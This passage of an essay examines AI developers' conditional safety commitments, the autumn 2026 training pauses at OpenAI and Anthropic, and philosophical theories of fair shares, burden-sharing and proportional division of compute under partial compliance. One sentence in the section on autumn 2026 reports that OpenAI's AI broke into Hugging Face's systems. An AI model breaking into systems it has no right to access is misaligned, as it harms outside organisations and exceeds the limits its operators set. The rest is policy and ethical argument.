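The last condition would still allow OpenAI to reduce its safeguards substantially. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 90 when a rival released a system at 20, OpenAI could drop to 25 and still be more protective than the rival. The limit on overall risk therefore matters much more, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it stays within that limit.

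The two companies' policies have opposite defaults. OpenAI has a requirement that it may relax once it confirms that a rival was careless. Anthropic promises to delay only once it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. If neither company can find out what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's requirement stays in place, while Anthropic's promise never takes effect. OpenAI's condition is also easier to observe, because a release is usually public, whereas Anthropic has to judge what its competitors will soon develop.

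### Objections to the conditional promises

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered this and other charges in October 2026 by listing decisions that had cost the company something, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

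Calvin's charge accurately describes the change. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly before any careless rival had tested it, which is better than breaking a promise in secret. But a promise to hold back is most useful when holding back would put the developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to be in that position. Amodei's list is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a loss, but competitors and regulators cannot use it to predict what the company will do next time.

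Another objection is that Anthropic, which gains commercially from continuing, itself decides whether its lead is significant and whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough. Its policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that becomes true, or to stop if he does notice. Amodei himself says in the essay Mowshowitz discusses that no one should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

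Conditional policies could also weaken one another. A small developer might release a model that is dangerous but not "highly capable" in Anthropic's sense, and OpenAI might relax its safeguards in response. If OpenAI could then no longer make a strong case for the safety of its next highly capable model, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would lapse, even though the small developer's model was not advanced enough to affect that promise directly. OpenAI's limit on overall risk might prevent this, and Anthropic has no clause that lowers its existing safeguards to match a rival's.

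In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position with rough numbers. The commenter supposes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome from (60 + 20p)% to 60%, where p is the probability that Anthropic would get there first if it stayed in the race.

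The result depends on whether Anthropic's presence makes the race more dangerous. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the extra haste lowered both chances by ten points, staying in would give 50 + 20p per cent, which is better than stopping only if Anthropic is more likely than not to win. He also concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so Anthropic would keep some of its influence if it slowed down. Even if staying in is a good bet, whether a rival's carelessness reduces what a developer owes the public is a separate moral question.

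### What the companies did in autumn 2026

Both companies held back that autumn without waiting for their competitors to agree. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. That summer, OpenAI had admitted that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

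Amodei had called for slower progress in September, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

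Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. How much time Anthropic lost relative to its rivals depends on whether they slowed down too. RogerDearnaley thinks safety problems delayed OpenAI by about as much. If so, Anthropic lost little time relative to OpenAI, but it may have lost six weeks to any developer that kept going. Amodei says the smaller-scale research Anthropic continued made up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

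Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, another LessWrong commenter, wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking such a public commitment would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock market debut. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, although other news in the essay may have affected the price.

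Anthropic's new waiting period shows more clearly what it will do alone. For 14 days after training a frontier model, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Anthropic is therefore accepting about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept under a common rule, though it may lengthen its own wait later.

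Amodei also wants legislation to control the overall pace of development. Congress could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, or block the training and deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers thresholds to a compute limit. Either rule would also bind careless competitors, which would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for not following its own recommendations.

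Altman and Brockman proposed shared industry standards that would limit how far AI may surpass people and require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. That commitment does not depend on what competitors do, though they want every frontier laboratory to make it. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. UA.News notes that the proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

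Neither company proposed a complete halt. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop it first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on what competitors do, so if the other two are enough on their own, he would oppose a full pause even if every rival complied. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone.

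## When competitors are known not to comply, does a developer owe more, less or the same?

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have to divide 90 units of safety work that protects everyone, such as research into detecting dangerous capabilities. If we ignore differences in size, a fair share is 30 units each, because that is what each would have to do if all three did their part. C then does nothing, and everybody knows it. A and B could still do 30 units each, do more to make up for C, or do less because C has let them down.

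Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in cases of aid, such as rescuing drowning people or giving to famine relief. David Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) also mentions fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In each case, several parties could together prevent some harm, each knows its fair share, and some choose not to do their share. The 90 units of safety work fit this description well, but a developer's duty to make its own models safe fits it less well, so the answer for that duty may be different.

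### The same: Murphy and Miller

In *Moral demands in nonideal theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that a duty to benefit others should not require anyone to sacrifice more because others fail to do their part. He calls this the compliance condition. Under it, A and B owe 30 units each, and the 30 units that C neglected stay undone.

Utilitarians believe that people should do as much good as they can, which means doing more whenever others do less. Murphy objects that this is unfair to those who comply, not that it asks too much of people in general. He sees helping others as a duty of the whole group able to help, and thinks each member owes only a fair share of it.

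Murphy limits how much people have to give up, but they may still need to change what they do. Richard Chappell, a critic of the view, accepted this in a discussion of his blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008). A commenter imagined a patient who needs two doses of a medicine and would only get sick from one. If two people owe him one dose each and one of them refuses, the other should not give him a single dose. Chappell replied that the other person still owes a sacrifice of the same size, but can make it in a way that helps. Similarly, A could use its 30 units on whichever part of the remaining work is most urgent.

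Among competitors, Murphy's limit could reduce what A has to do. *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) quotes a more exact version, on which people must make sacrifices only until they are no better off than they would be if everyone complied. Suppose each unit of safety work costs $1 million, and C uses the money it saved to take $12 million in profit from A. If everyone had complied, A's safety work would have left it $30 million worse off. A has lost $12 million to C, so it reaches the limit after 18 units. Murphy was writing about people who help others, and he might not count lost profits. A regulator applying his view to companies would have to decide whether to count them.

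Miller reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about responsibility. C could have done its work and chose not to, so C remains responsible for it, and Miller thinks it would be wrong to pass that work to A and B. He accepts that they may have a humanitarian obligation to do some of it, but he thinks no one may force them to. On his view, a regulator could order A to do 30 units but could only ask it to do the other 15. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply in *Partial Compliance Theory* that people commonly help the victims of wrongdoing without denying that the wrongdoers are responsible.

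### More: taking up the slack

If A and B take up the slack, they do 45 units each and finish the work. Peter Singer defended this kind of answer in "Famine, Affluence and Morality", his essay on the duty to relieve distant suffering. He considered the objection that nobody should have to give more than £5, because £5 from each well-off person would be enough. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, recounts Singer's reply that others are not giving, and that anyone who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering.

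One can agree with Singer here without being a utilitarian. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss his example of ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore, each able to rescue all ten. If a falling tree cut off nine of the adults, the tenth would have to save as many children as she could without unreasonable sacrifice. The children need her just as much if the nine have walked away. A and B are in a similar position. If C had gone bankrupt, only A and B could do the work, and even Murphy could accept that a fair share was now 45 units. It is hard to explain to the people at risk why they should get less protection because C is unwilling rather than unable.

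Kugelberg and Stemplowska also doubt that anyone can fix the shares at a particular moment. Suppose a regulator calculates them in January, a fourth developer enters the market in March and C stops working in June. If the regulator may recalculate the shares in March, it needs some reason not to do so again in June. They add that if one adult saved all ten children with no noticeable sacrifice, the other nine adults would have nobody left to save. What each person owes must therefore depend partly on what others have done. Murphy could reply that his condition rules out only increases in what people must sacrifice. That reply is consistent, but it means he can't defend the condition by saying that everyone's share is fixed in advance.

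A duty to take up the slack needs a limit too. If B also stopped, A would face all 90 units. *The limits of nonideal duties*, a partial defence of Murphy, notes that people who support taking up the slack tend not to say where the duty ends. A limit based on reasonable cost would help, although it might be hard to say what cost is reasonable for a company.

Another worry is that C might do its share only if it expected the work to go undone otherwise. Chahboun's *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* treats this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A and C would each prefer the other to do the missing work, but each might do it rather than leave a serious danger in place. C can exploit this by making it obvious that it will not do the work. The problem is probably worse among companies than among strangers at a pond, because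 companies deal with one another repeatedly and can plan on a conscientious competitor doing the work for them.

### Less: fair play and pointless sacrifices

The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed, gives A a reason to do less. Under this principle, people who benefit when others accept the burdens of a shared scheme owe it to them to accept the same burdens. C has accepted no burden, so A owes C nothing. But B has done its 30 units, and A would be taking advantage of B by not doing the same. Fair play would stop giving A a reason to continue only if B stopped too. Even then, A might owe something to the public, since fair play concerns only what participants in the scheme owe one another.

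Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, gives a different argument for "less". It concerns Rawls's natural duty of justice, the duty to support just institutions and help create them where they do not exist. She argues that, in general, this duty requires less of people the more others fail to comply. In her example, John, a British shopkeeper, wants to help make his country's economy fairer. Doing his share would mean putting off refurbishing his shop. But reform would succeed only if many citizens supported it, and John can be virtually certain that most of them won't. Valentini concludes that justice does not require him to waste his money.

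Valentini qualifies the conclusion in three ways. It holds only if John is nearly certain that his effort would achieve nothing, and he should still show others that he is willing to help unless doing so is clearly pointless. People who are partly responsible for an injustice may have to oppose it even without hope of success, as a credible way of expressing regret. If John saves money because justice no longer requires his contribution, he can afford to give more to people in need and should do so.

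Valentini's argument applies to developers only when one developer's effort is useless without the others'. Suppose A, B and C agreed to fund a joint testing institute that could not open with fewer than two contributors. If B and C both refused, A would have no reason to pay for an empty building. The argument doesn't apply to research on detecting dangerous capabilities, because A's 30 units help even if nobody else does any. Valentini also thinks that when only a minority shirk, the others still owe their fair shares as a matter of justice. Those others may have to do more out of beneficence, but nobody has a right to demand it unless they have accepted a role or contract that requires it. Developers could therefore agree as an industry to cover for any member who defaults. A and B would then owe the 45 units to the other parties to the agreement.

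Schwenkenbecher accepts that a country may cut its emissions by less than its fair share if its contribution would be pointless, or if holding back would probably persuade others to cooperate. Her example of pointlessness is a wardrobe that four people could lift but three can't. She thinks neither exception applied to climate change when she was writing, because every cut in emissions helped and one country's refusal was likely to encourage others to refuse. At the time, Australia had promised to cut its emissions by 5% whatever happened and by 25% if there was an ambitious global deal. Henry Shue, whom she quotes, is much more critical of refusing to do even one's own share than of refusing to do more than one's share until others do theirs. This distinction also matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have made some of their promises depend on other developers.

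### Who is treated unfairly?

Murphy does not think that asking A for 45 units is unfair, at least in the standard sense of the word, because the principle that A must do as much good as it can applies to everyone equally, including C. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, disagrees. He imagines a prisoner, Jake, who does a month of extra work in return for a promise of extra rations. The warden then demands another month. Jake has been cheated, and the warden could not defend himself by saying that he treats every prisoner the same way. Likewise, people should divide a common burden among everyone who ought to bear it, even if some of them won't. Asking A and B for 45 units each breaks this principle, although it treats the two of them alike.

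Horton thinks a fairness objection can be weak or strong, depending on how burdensome the extra work is and what is at stake, so he does not conclude that A may stop at 30. Suppose Jane and John come across two drowning children and John refuses to help. If Jane can save both with little sacrifice, the unfairness to her is slight and she should save the second child. By the same reasoning, A should do 15 extra units if they cost it a day's revenue and would prevent serious harm. If the extra units would force A to close half its business, its objection might be decisive. This view seems more plausible than Murphy's fixed limit, which gives the same answer in both cases. Murphy does allow that the limit may not apply to some special emergencies.

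Chappell raises a further problem for anyone who appeals to fairness to justify stopping at 30. If A and B do the work C left undone, they take on a moderate extra burden. If they don't, the people who needed protection suffer and may lose far more, though they have done nothing wrong either. Chappell concludes that fairness itself supports protecting them.

A Murphyan can answer that C is the one treating those people unfairly. Finley agrees that the shirker is to blame, but thinks the others can still have a duty to do more. He calls people like C "burden dumpers" and says they wrong both the people they fail to help and those who do the work instead. His real-world example is Italy, which started a naval rescue programme after more than 300 migrants died in a shipwreck near Lampedusa in 2013. The programme is credited with rescuing some 200,000 people in the year it ran. Italy thought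 bearing the cost alone was unfair and asked the rest of the European Union to help, but it could still accept that it had a duty to rescue people.

Burden dumpers may try to avoid responsibility by pointing to one another. Suppose no developer can do more than 45 units, and both B and C do nothing. A does 45, and the other 45 go undone. B can say that A would still have had to do 45 if B had helped and C had not, so B added nothing to A's burden. C can say the same about B. Finley discusses a similar case with three swimmers and six drowning children and rejects the excuse. B and C each ignored good reasons to help, and their failures together were enough to put the extra burden on A, so A has a complaint against both.

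A practical advantage of Finley's view is that a regulator could require A and B to do 45 units each while the danger is urgent, and later make C pay them for the extra work. At $1 million a unit, C would owe each of them $15 million. The public would be protected and A and B would recover their money, although C would lose little by waiting unless it also faced a penalty. If the work could safely wait, the regulator should make C do it instead. Schwenkenbecher similarly thinks the case for taking up the slack is stronger when the harm would be an injustice and nobody could undo it later.

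### Duties not to endanger people

Murphy does not extend his theory to duties such as the duty not to kill. Those duties are individual, he writes, because "we are not in it together, but each on our own". Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that a group of bystanders has to divide up a rescue, but every person has a complete duty not to harm others wrongfully. Suppose developers A, B and C each have to run 100 tests on their own models. These are separate duties rather than a shared task of 300 tests, so if C skips its tests, A still owes 100. The compliance condition does not reduce that number. Taking up the slack doesn't increase it either, because A usually has no access to C's model, though A could warn the authorities about C.

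In *Climate Justice*, Hohl asks whether the usual objections to taking up the slack left by others, that it is too demanding and unfair, still hold when the duty is to avoid harming people. She thinks cutting one's emissions is a duty of that kind. Compute caps would raise a similar difficulty if the danger came from the total compute that developers used, because no developer could work out a safe amount for itself without knowing how much the others were using. If C exceeded its allowance, A might have to use less than its original allowance.

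Rivals' non-compliance is a weaker excuse for endangering people than for refusing to give more aid. Suppose two neighbours each promise to pay half the cost of a village ambulance, and one backs out. The other can reasonably say that she has paid her half and that the rest of her money is hers. Now suppose two delivery companies drive through the village, and one starts speeding. The other may lose customers if it keeps to the limit, but that doesn't entitle it to speed. The villagers are already in more danger, and a second speeding company would increase it.

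Valentini's account of justice helps explain the difference. Someone who acts from beneficence uses her own resources for another person's sake, whereas a person with a claim of justice can demand what others owe him. People have a strong claim that A not expose them to serious danger, and they do not lose it when B ignores the same claim. If A runs fewer safety tests, it keeps more of its own money but also imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it and may gain nothing from it.

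A developer could object that no useful product is completely safe, so it owes the public only reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends partly on cost. A three-month delay might cost A $20 million if B waits too, but $200 million if B goes ahead. This is probably the best argument that competitors' conduct can reduce a duty of care, and it might justify dropping a precaution that has almost no effect. It is less convincing for important precautions, because A could keep the extra $180 million in business only by exposing people to the danger, just as the delivery company could keep its orders only by speeding.

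Sometimes a rival's recklessness means that a developer has to be more careful. If the rival's model gives people instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, a model from the developer that explains how to spray liquids over a large area may become dangerous, although it would have been harmless before.

### The argument from total risk

A developer might accept all this and still argue that being less careful would make the public safer overall. If A moved faster, it might take customers from a reckless competitor or gain more influence over that competitor's behavior. Suppose A and B each independently have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are careful and a 4% chance if they are lax. If their individual risks are a and b, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With these invented figures, the total risk is as follows.

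| A | B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1.99% |
| Careful | Lax | 4.96% |
| Lax | Careful | 4.96% |
| Lax | Lax | 7.84% |

If B is lax, A raises the total risk from 4.96% to 7.84% by becoming lax too. A's laxity would offset this increase only if it caused B to cut its own risk to 1%, the level A had when it was careful, and the public would be better off only if B's risk fell even lower.

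Even a 90% chance that A's laxity would make B careful would not be enough. If B otherwise stayed lax, its average risk would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%, which is still too high. Driving B out of business would be more effective, since B's risk would then be zero, but A would need at least a 75% chance of succeeding to bring B's average risk down to 1% (0.25 × 4%), assuming B stayed lax if it survived.

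These results depend on the two risks being independent. At the other extreme, the same terrorist might use whichever model had weak safeguards, and either model would lead to the same catastrophe. The total risk would then be 4% whether or not A was careful, so A could make the kind of marginal argument that Anthropic's policy allows. If both were lax, B could make the same argument. Real risks probably overlap partly, and a developer that relies on the overlap should have to show how large it is.

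The argument is stronger against a pause. Pausing reduces A's own risk, but B may speed up to take advantage and become more dangerous. If B's risk starts at 4%, the pause stops being worthwhile when that risk rises above the figure in the last column.

| A's risk without a pause | A's risk with a pause | Break-even risk for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 4.96% |
| 4% | 0% | 7.84% |
| 4% | 1% | 6.91% |

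In the first two rows A stops entirely, and in the third it pauses to become careful and then resumes. If A is already careful, an increase of just under one percentage point in B's risk cancels the benefit of stopping, so a careful developer could have a good reason to stay in the market. A lax developer has much less reason to stay, because B's risk would have to rise by nearly three-quarters to cancel the benefit of a pause that made A careful.

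Someone with a strict view about harming could reject the calculation even when it favours A. Most people who accept a constraint against killing think it is wrong to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. On this view, A may not endanger people to make B less dangerous. The objection seems weaker if both developers endanger the same people and each person would be safer overall, because A would not be sacrificing anyone to benefit others. It is stronger if A endangers people in one country to protect people in another.

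### What evidence would be enough, and who should judge it?

If developer A wants to be less careful because of a rival, B, it would need to show how its own laxity would make B safer. Evidence that B is reckless would not be enough, since B was already lax in every calculation where A's laxity made things worse. Sufficient evidence might be a binding promise from B to adopt strong safeguards if A releases a certain model early, or financial records showing that B would almost certainly close. It is hard to think of many other cases.

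Evidence about a pause would be easier to find. B might well speed up if it is short of chips and A's pause would free up space in rented data centres, but the pause would probably change little if B is already working as fast as its chips and staff allow. Researchers could also compare B's release dates, purchases of compute and safety testing before and after A's earlier delays. Testing matters because a faster B is more dangerous only if it also takes greater risks. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 might eventually provide some evidence about other developers, though the effects of two delays so close together would be hard to separate.

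These risk estimates would be uncertain, so the conclusion should hold across the plausible range. Suppose evaluators think A's pause would raise B's risk to somewhere between 4.2% and 6%. For a lax A that would use the pause to become careful, the whole range is below the break-even figure of 6.91%, so the pause is worthwhile. For a careful A that would stop entirely, the break-even figure of 4.96% falls within the range, so the pause may or may not be worthwhile. It then matters which mistake would be easier to correct. A can end a pause, but it can't take back a model once someone has stolen its weights. However, A might never recover a lead that it lost to B by pausing.

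A should not be the only judge of whether it may take fewer precautions, because it would profit from deciding that it may. It also lacks B's confidential records. A public regulator could demand information from both companies and have independent experts check their estimates. The regulator should require A to prove its case before reducing its precautions, and withdraw permission if B's behaviour changes. A would not need anyone's approval to pause voluntarily. But if it cited B's likely reaction as a reason to refuse a pause that the regulator wanted, the regulator should examine that claim too.

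If the regulator has authority over B, it would do better to require B to be careful as well than to let A be lax. This would reduce the total risk from 4.96% to 1.99%. A's argument is worth considering mainly when B is outside the regulator's authority, for example because it operates abroad. But the regulator would then have little access to B's records, so A would find it harder to prove that its own laxity would make B safer.

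## What would it mean to share the burden in proportion?

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A regulator dividing limited compute this way would first have to decide how strong each developer's claim is and how to handle permits it cannot split. Engineers and economists have other rules, and one that engineers call "proportional fairness" often produces equal shares. If three developers want 60, 30 and 10 units of compute and the limit is 40, the largest could get anything from 15 to 35 units, depending on the rule.

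### Broome's theory

For Broome, a claim is a reason to give somebody a good, where that reason is also a duty owed to the person. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller imagines needing an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour he has helped may owe him one, but most people with onions don't. Broome lists needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the possible sources of claims, but he doesn't offer a complete theory of where claims come from. His account therefore leaves open what should give an AI developer a claim to compute, or to be spared a cost.

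Broome starts from the principle that equal claims deserve equal treatment. When one claim is stronger, he thinks it should be satisfied more, but the weaker one should still be partly satisfied. Piller admits that one could also extend the principle to unequal claims by giving everything to whoever has the stronger claim. He thinks that would be unfair if, say, two people had produced something together and one had contributed more.

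Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the theory as a formula. If E is the amount available and s_i is the strength of developer i's claim, then developer i's share is

x_i = E × s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n).

With 30 units of compute and claims of strength 2 and 1, the shares are 20 and 10.

Claims also differ in amount. Wintein and Heilmann (2024) give two examples in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*. In the first, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Both debts are equally binding, so each creditor should get the same percentage of what he is owed, which gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30. In the second, Anna has spent one day a week on a joint project worth 20, and Beta has spent three. Each has a claim to part of the same 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna gets 5 and Beta 15. A compute cap could resemble either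 case. If a law had promised each developer a certain amount of compute, a shortage would be like Romeo's debts. If the developers had built a data centre together, the shortage would be more like Anna and Beta's project.

Broome's notion of fairness is purely comparative. Romeo would be just as fair if he gave Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and kept the rest, because the two creditors' claims would still be equally satisfied. Broome agrees that Romeo ought to pay them as much as he can, but he regards this as a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann count it as part of fairness. If a regulator left half the permitted compute unused for no good reason, all three would criticise the decision, but only Wintein and Heilmann would call it unfair.

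Other values can outweigh fairness. Suppose a doctor can save either one patient or two others, and all three have equally strong claims. Treating nobody would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, but the doctor should treat someone. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when one can save either five people or one, only a coin toss would be fair, but one should save the five without tossing a coin because the greater good overrides fairness. Similarly, if a secure data centre had room for only one more model, a regulator might have to give the space to developer A's very dangerous model even though developer C had an equal claim to it.

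### From goods to burdens

Broome's theory is about dividing goods, but being spared a burden is also a good. In one of Piller's examples, two people finish a job early, and one has to stay while the other goes home. Whoever contributed more has the stronger claim to be spared the extra hours.

Under a compute cap, a proportional rule gives the same result whether it divides the compute or the cuts. If the three developers want 60, 30 and 10 units and only 40 are available, they must give up 60 in total. Dividing the 40 available units in proportion to their requests gives them 24, 12 and 4. Dividing the 60 units of cuts in the same proportion takes away 36, 18 and 6, which leaves them with the same amounts.

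Costs are harder to divide, because there is no obvious starting point from which to measure relief. Suppose the three developers must fund a $12 million testing programme. A and B have equally strong claims to be spared, and C's claim is twice as strong, perhaps because it is much poorer. The regulator could divide the bill in at least three arguably proportional ways.

| Method | A pays | B pays | C pays |
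|---|---|---|---|
| Each starts out liable for $12 million, and the regulator shares out $24 million of relief in the ratio 1:1:2 | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| Each starts out liable for $6 million, and the regulator shares out $6 million of relief in the ratio 1:1:2 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| Each pays in inverse proportion to the strength of its claim, in the ratio 2:2:1 | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |

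The regulator could avoid this choice by dividing the burden in proportion to how strong the reason is for each developer to bear it. If A creates three times as much of the danger as B, for instance, A would bear three times as much of the burden. This is simpler, but it works only if the regulator can say why a developer should bear the burden.

None of these methods determines how large the total burden should be. As with skipped safety tests, that depends on the protection the public is entitled to, not on how the developers compare with one another.

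### Lotteries for indivisible permits

Whether people can usefully divide something depends on what they need it for. Sharadin points out that $1,000 is normally divisible, but not if someone needs the whole sum for a life-saving operation. Similarly, if developer C needs at least 10 units of compute to train a model, 4 units may be useless to it.

Suppose a regulator can allow only one very large training run, and developers A and B have equally strong claims to the permit. If the regulator chose A outright, it would give B's claim no weight. Broome recommends a lottery, which treats A and B equally in one respect by giving them the same chance, although only one of them gets the permit. On Broome's theory, giving the permit to neither would be fairer still, but the regulator would also have to consider the benefits of the training run. Piller notes that rival firms might prefer that neither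 get it, because each might rather go without a public resource than fall behind the other.

Several commentators think that, for Broome, a chance of getting the good stands in for a share of it. Sharadin similarly calls a chance a "surrogate" for satisfying the claim. Piller considers this a misreading. Someone who splits a cake has nothing left to distribute, but after A and B each receive a 50% chance of a permit, there is still a whole permit that only one of them will get. In Piller's view, the lottery partly satisfies the demand for fairness but does not satisfy the loser's claim even in part.

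If A's claim were twice as strong as B's, a lottery weighted by strength would give A a two-thirds chance and B a one-third chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds such a lottery highly implausible when claims are very unequal. He imagines a medicine that could save one person's life or another person's little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give the medicine to the person with the injured finger about once in a thousand draws. Hooker sees nothing unfair about just giving it to the person who would otherwise die.

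Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in such cases. It is unfair to give the weaker claimant no chance, but a lottery risks the unfair result of that claimant winning. If the claims are in the ratio 51:49, the weaker claimant loses a 49% chance without a lottery, which is a serious loss, and it would hardly matter if that claimant won. If the ratio is 90:10, the weaker claimant loses only a small chance without a lottery, but it would be very unfair if that claimant won. Piller therefore thinks lotteries are fair overall only when the claims are similar in strength, and quotes Broome recommending them for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

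This is a good answer to Hooker, but it makes the theory less useful to an official who wants to know whether 70:30 is close enough for a lottery. Piller accepts that the official would need to make an ethical judgement that the theory doesn't supply.

Hugh Lazenby rejects weighing the two kinds of fairness against each other and thinks a fair outcome always takes priority over any fairness a lottery adds. If so, the regulator should give A the permit whenever A's claim is even slightly stronger. If it first judged the claims equal and then discovered that the ratio was 51:49, B's chance would drop from half to nothing. Piller's approach avoids this sudden drop, and he says it also answers Lazenby's worries, though he does not discuss them in detail.

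A regulator with several permits may not need a lottery. Wintein and Heilmann (2017) proposed dividing indivisible goods with apportionment methods, which countries use to share out seats in a parliament. Suppose there are four permits, and developers A, B and C have claims in the ratio 60:30:10. Their exact shares would be 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 permits. One common method divides each claim by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and awards permits to the largest results. The four largest are 60, 20 and 12 for A and 30 for B, so A gets three permits, B gets one and C gets none. Another method gives everyone a permit first and would end with two, one and one, so the choice of method can determine whether a small developer gets a permit at all.

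### Can anyone measure the strength of a claim?

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for Broome's lotteries. If Ann needs a medicine to save her life and Bryant needs it to save his finger, Ann's claim is clearly stronger, but nobody can say exactly how much stronger. If Charles needs it to save his arm, he should have a better chance than Bryant, but nobody knows how much better. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that fairness can't require the impossible, so it can't require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

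Sharadin replies that the objection would also apply to dividing money or grain, since doing that fairly also depends on how strong people's claims are. Few people think it fair to give all the grain to whoever has the slightly stronger claim, so any plausible theory of fairness has to compare strengths. He adds that the formula needs only the ratios between them. If Ann and Amy would both die without the medicine, they should have equal chances of getting it, even if nobody can express the strength of their claims as a number.

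When even the ratio is unknown, Sharadin thinks people should look for rules of thumb that approximate the theory. He compares this with the view that rational people update their exact degrees of confidence when they get new evidence. Hardly anyone knows how confident they are to the nearest percentage point, but that doesn't make updating this way a bad standard of rationality.

Piller thinks proportions are often easy to measure. If one person worked nine hours on a shared task and the other worked one, the ratio is obvious. When the ratio isn't obvious, there may be a range of reasonable numbers rather than a hidden correct one, and a regulator could pick a number from that range at random.

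A range can still narrow the answer considerably. Suppose A and B are dividing 40 units of compute, and experts agree only that B's claim is between 1.5 and 2.5 times as strong as A's. A proportional split would give B between 24 units (40 × 1.5/2.5) and about 28.6 units (40 × 2.5/3.5). The regulator could rule out equal shares, but it would still have to settle a dispute over about 4.6 units, which could be worth a lot of money.

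Sharadin's reply succeeds as a defence of the theory, but it helps regulators less if developers can hire lawyers to dispute every number. A regulator may then prefer a cruder rule that leaves less to dispute.

### Unfairness without claims

In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) doubts that fairness is always about claims in Broome's sense. He argues that if it were, we could not use fairness to decide who should have which claims or how to distribute goods that we don't owe to anyone, and people could not have a claim to be treated fairly.

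In one of his examples, a divorced father takes his older daughter to the zoo but leaves out her younger sister. He doesn't take the neighbour's daughter either, but he seems to have wronged only his own. This difference is hard to explain if neither the younger daughter nor the neighbour's daughter had a claim to the trip. One could say that the younger daughter has a claim to whatever her sister gets, or a claim to fair treatment. But if she has that claim *because* fairness requires equal treatment, then claims cannot fully explain fairness.

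Tomlin's objection matters for AI developers because laws create many of the claims a regulator would have to satisfy. Suppose a law gave A a right to 90% of all permitted compute only because A had lobbied for it. If that right counted as a claim, a regulator who followed the law would be satisfying claims in proportion, yet B could reasonably call the law unfair. A defender of Broome could answer that a legal right isn't a moral claim unless there is a good reason for it. That seems right, but the regulator then needs some other principle for judging which reasons are good, so Broome's theory is most useful after people have agreed on the claims.

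### Log-proportional fairness

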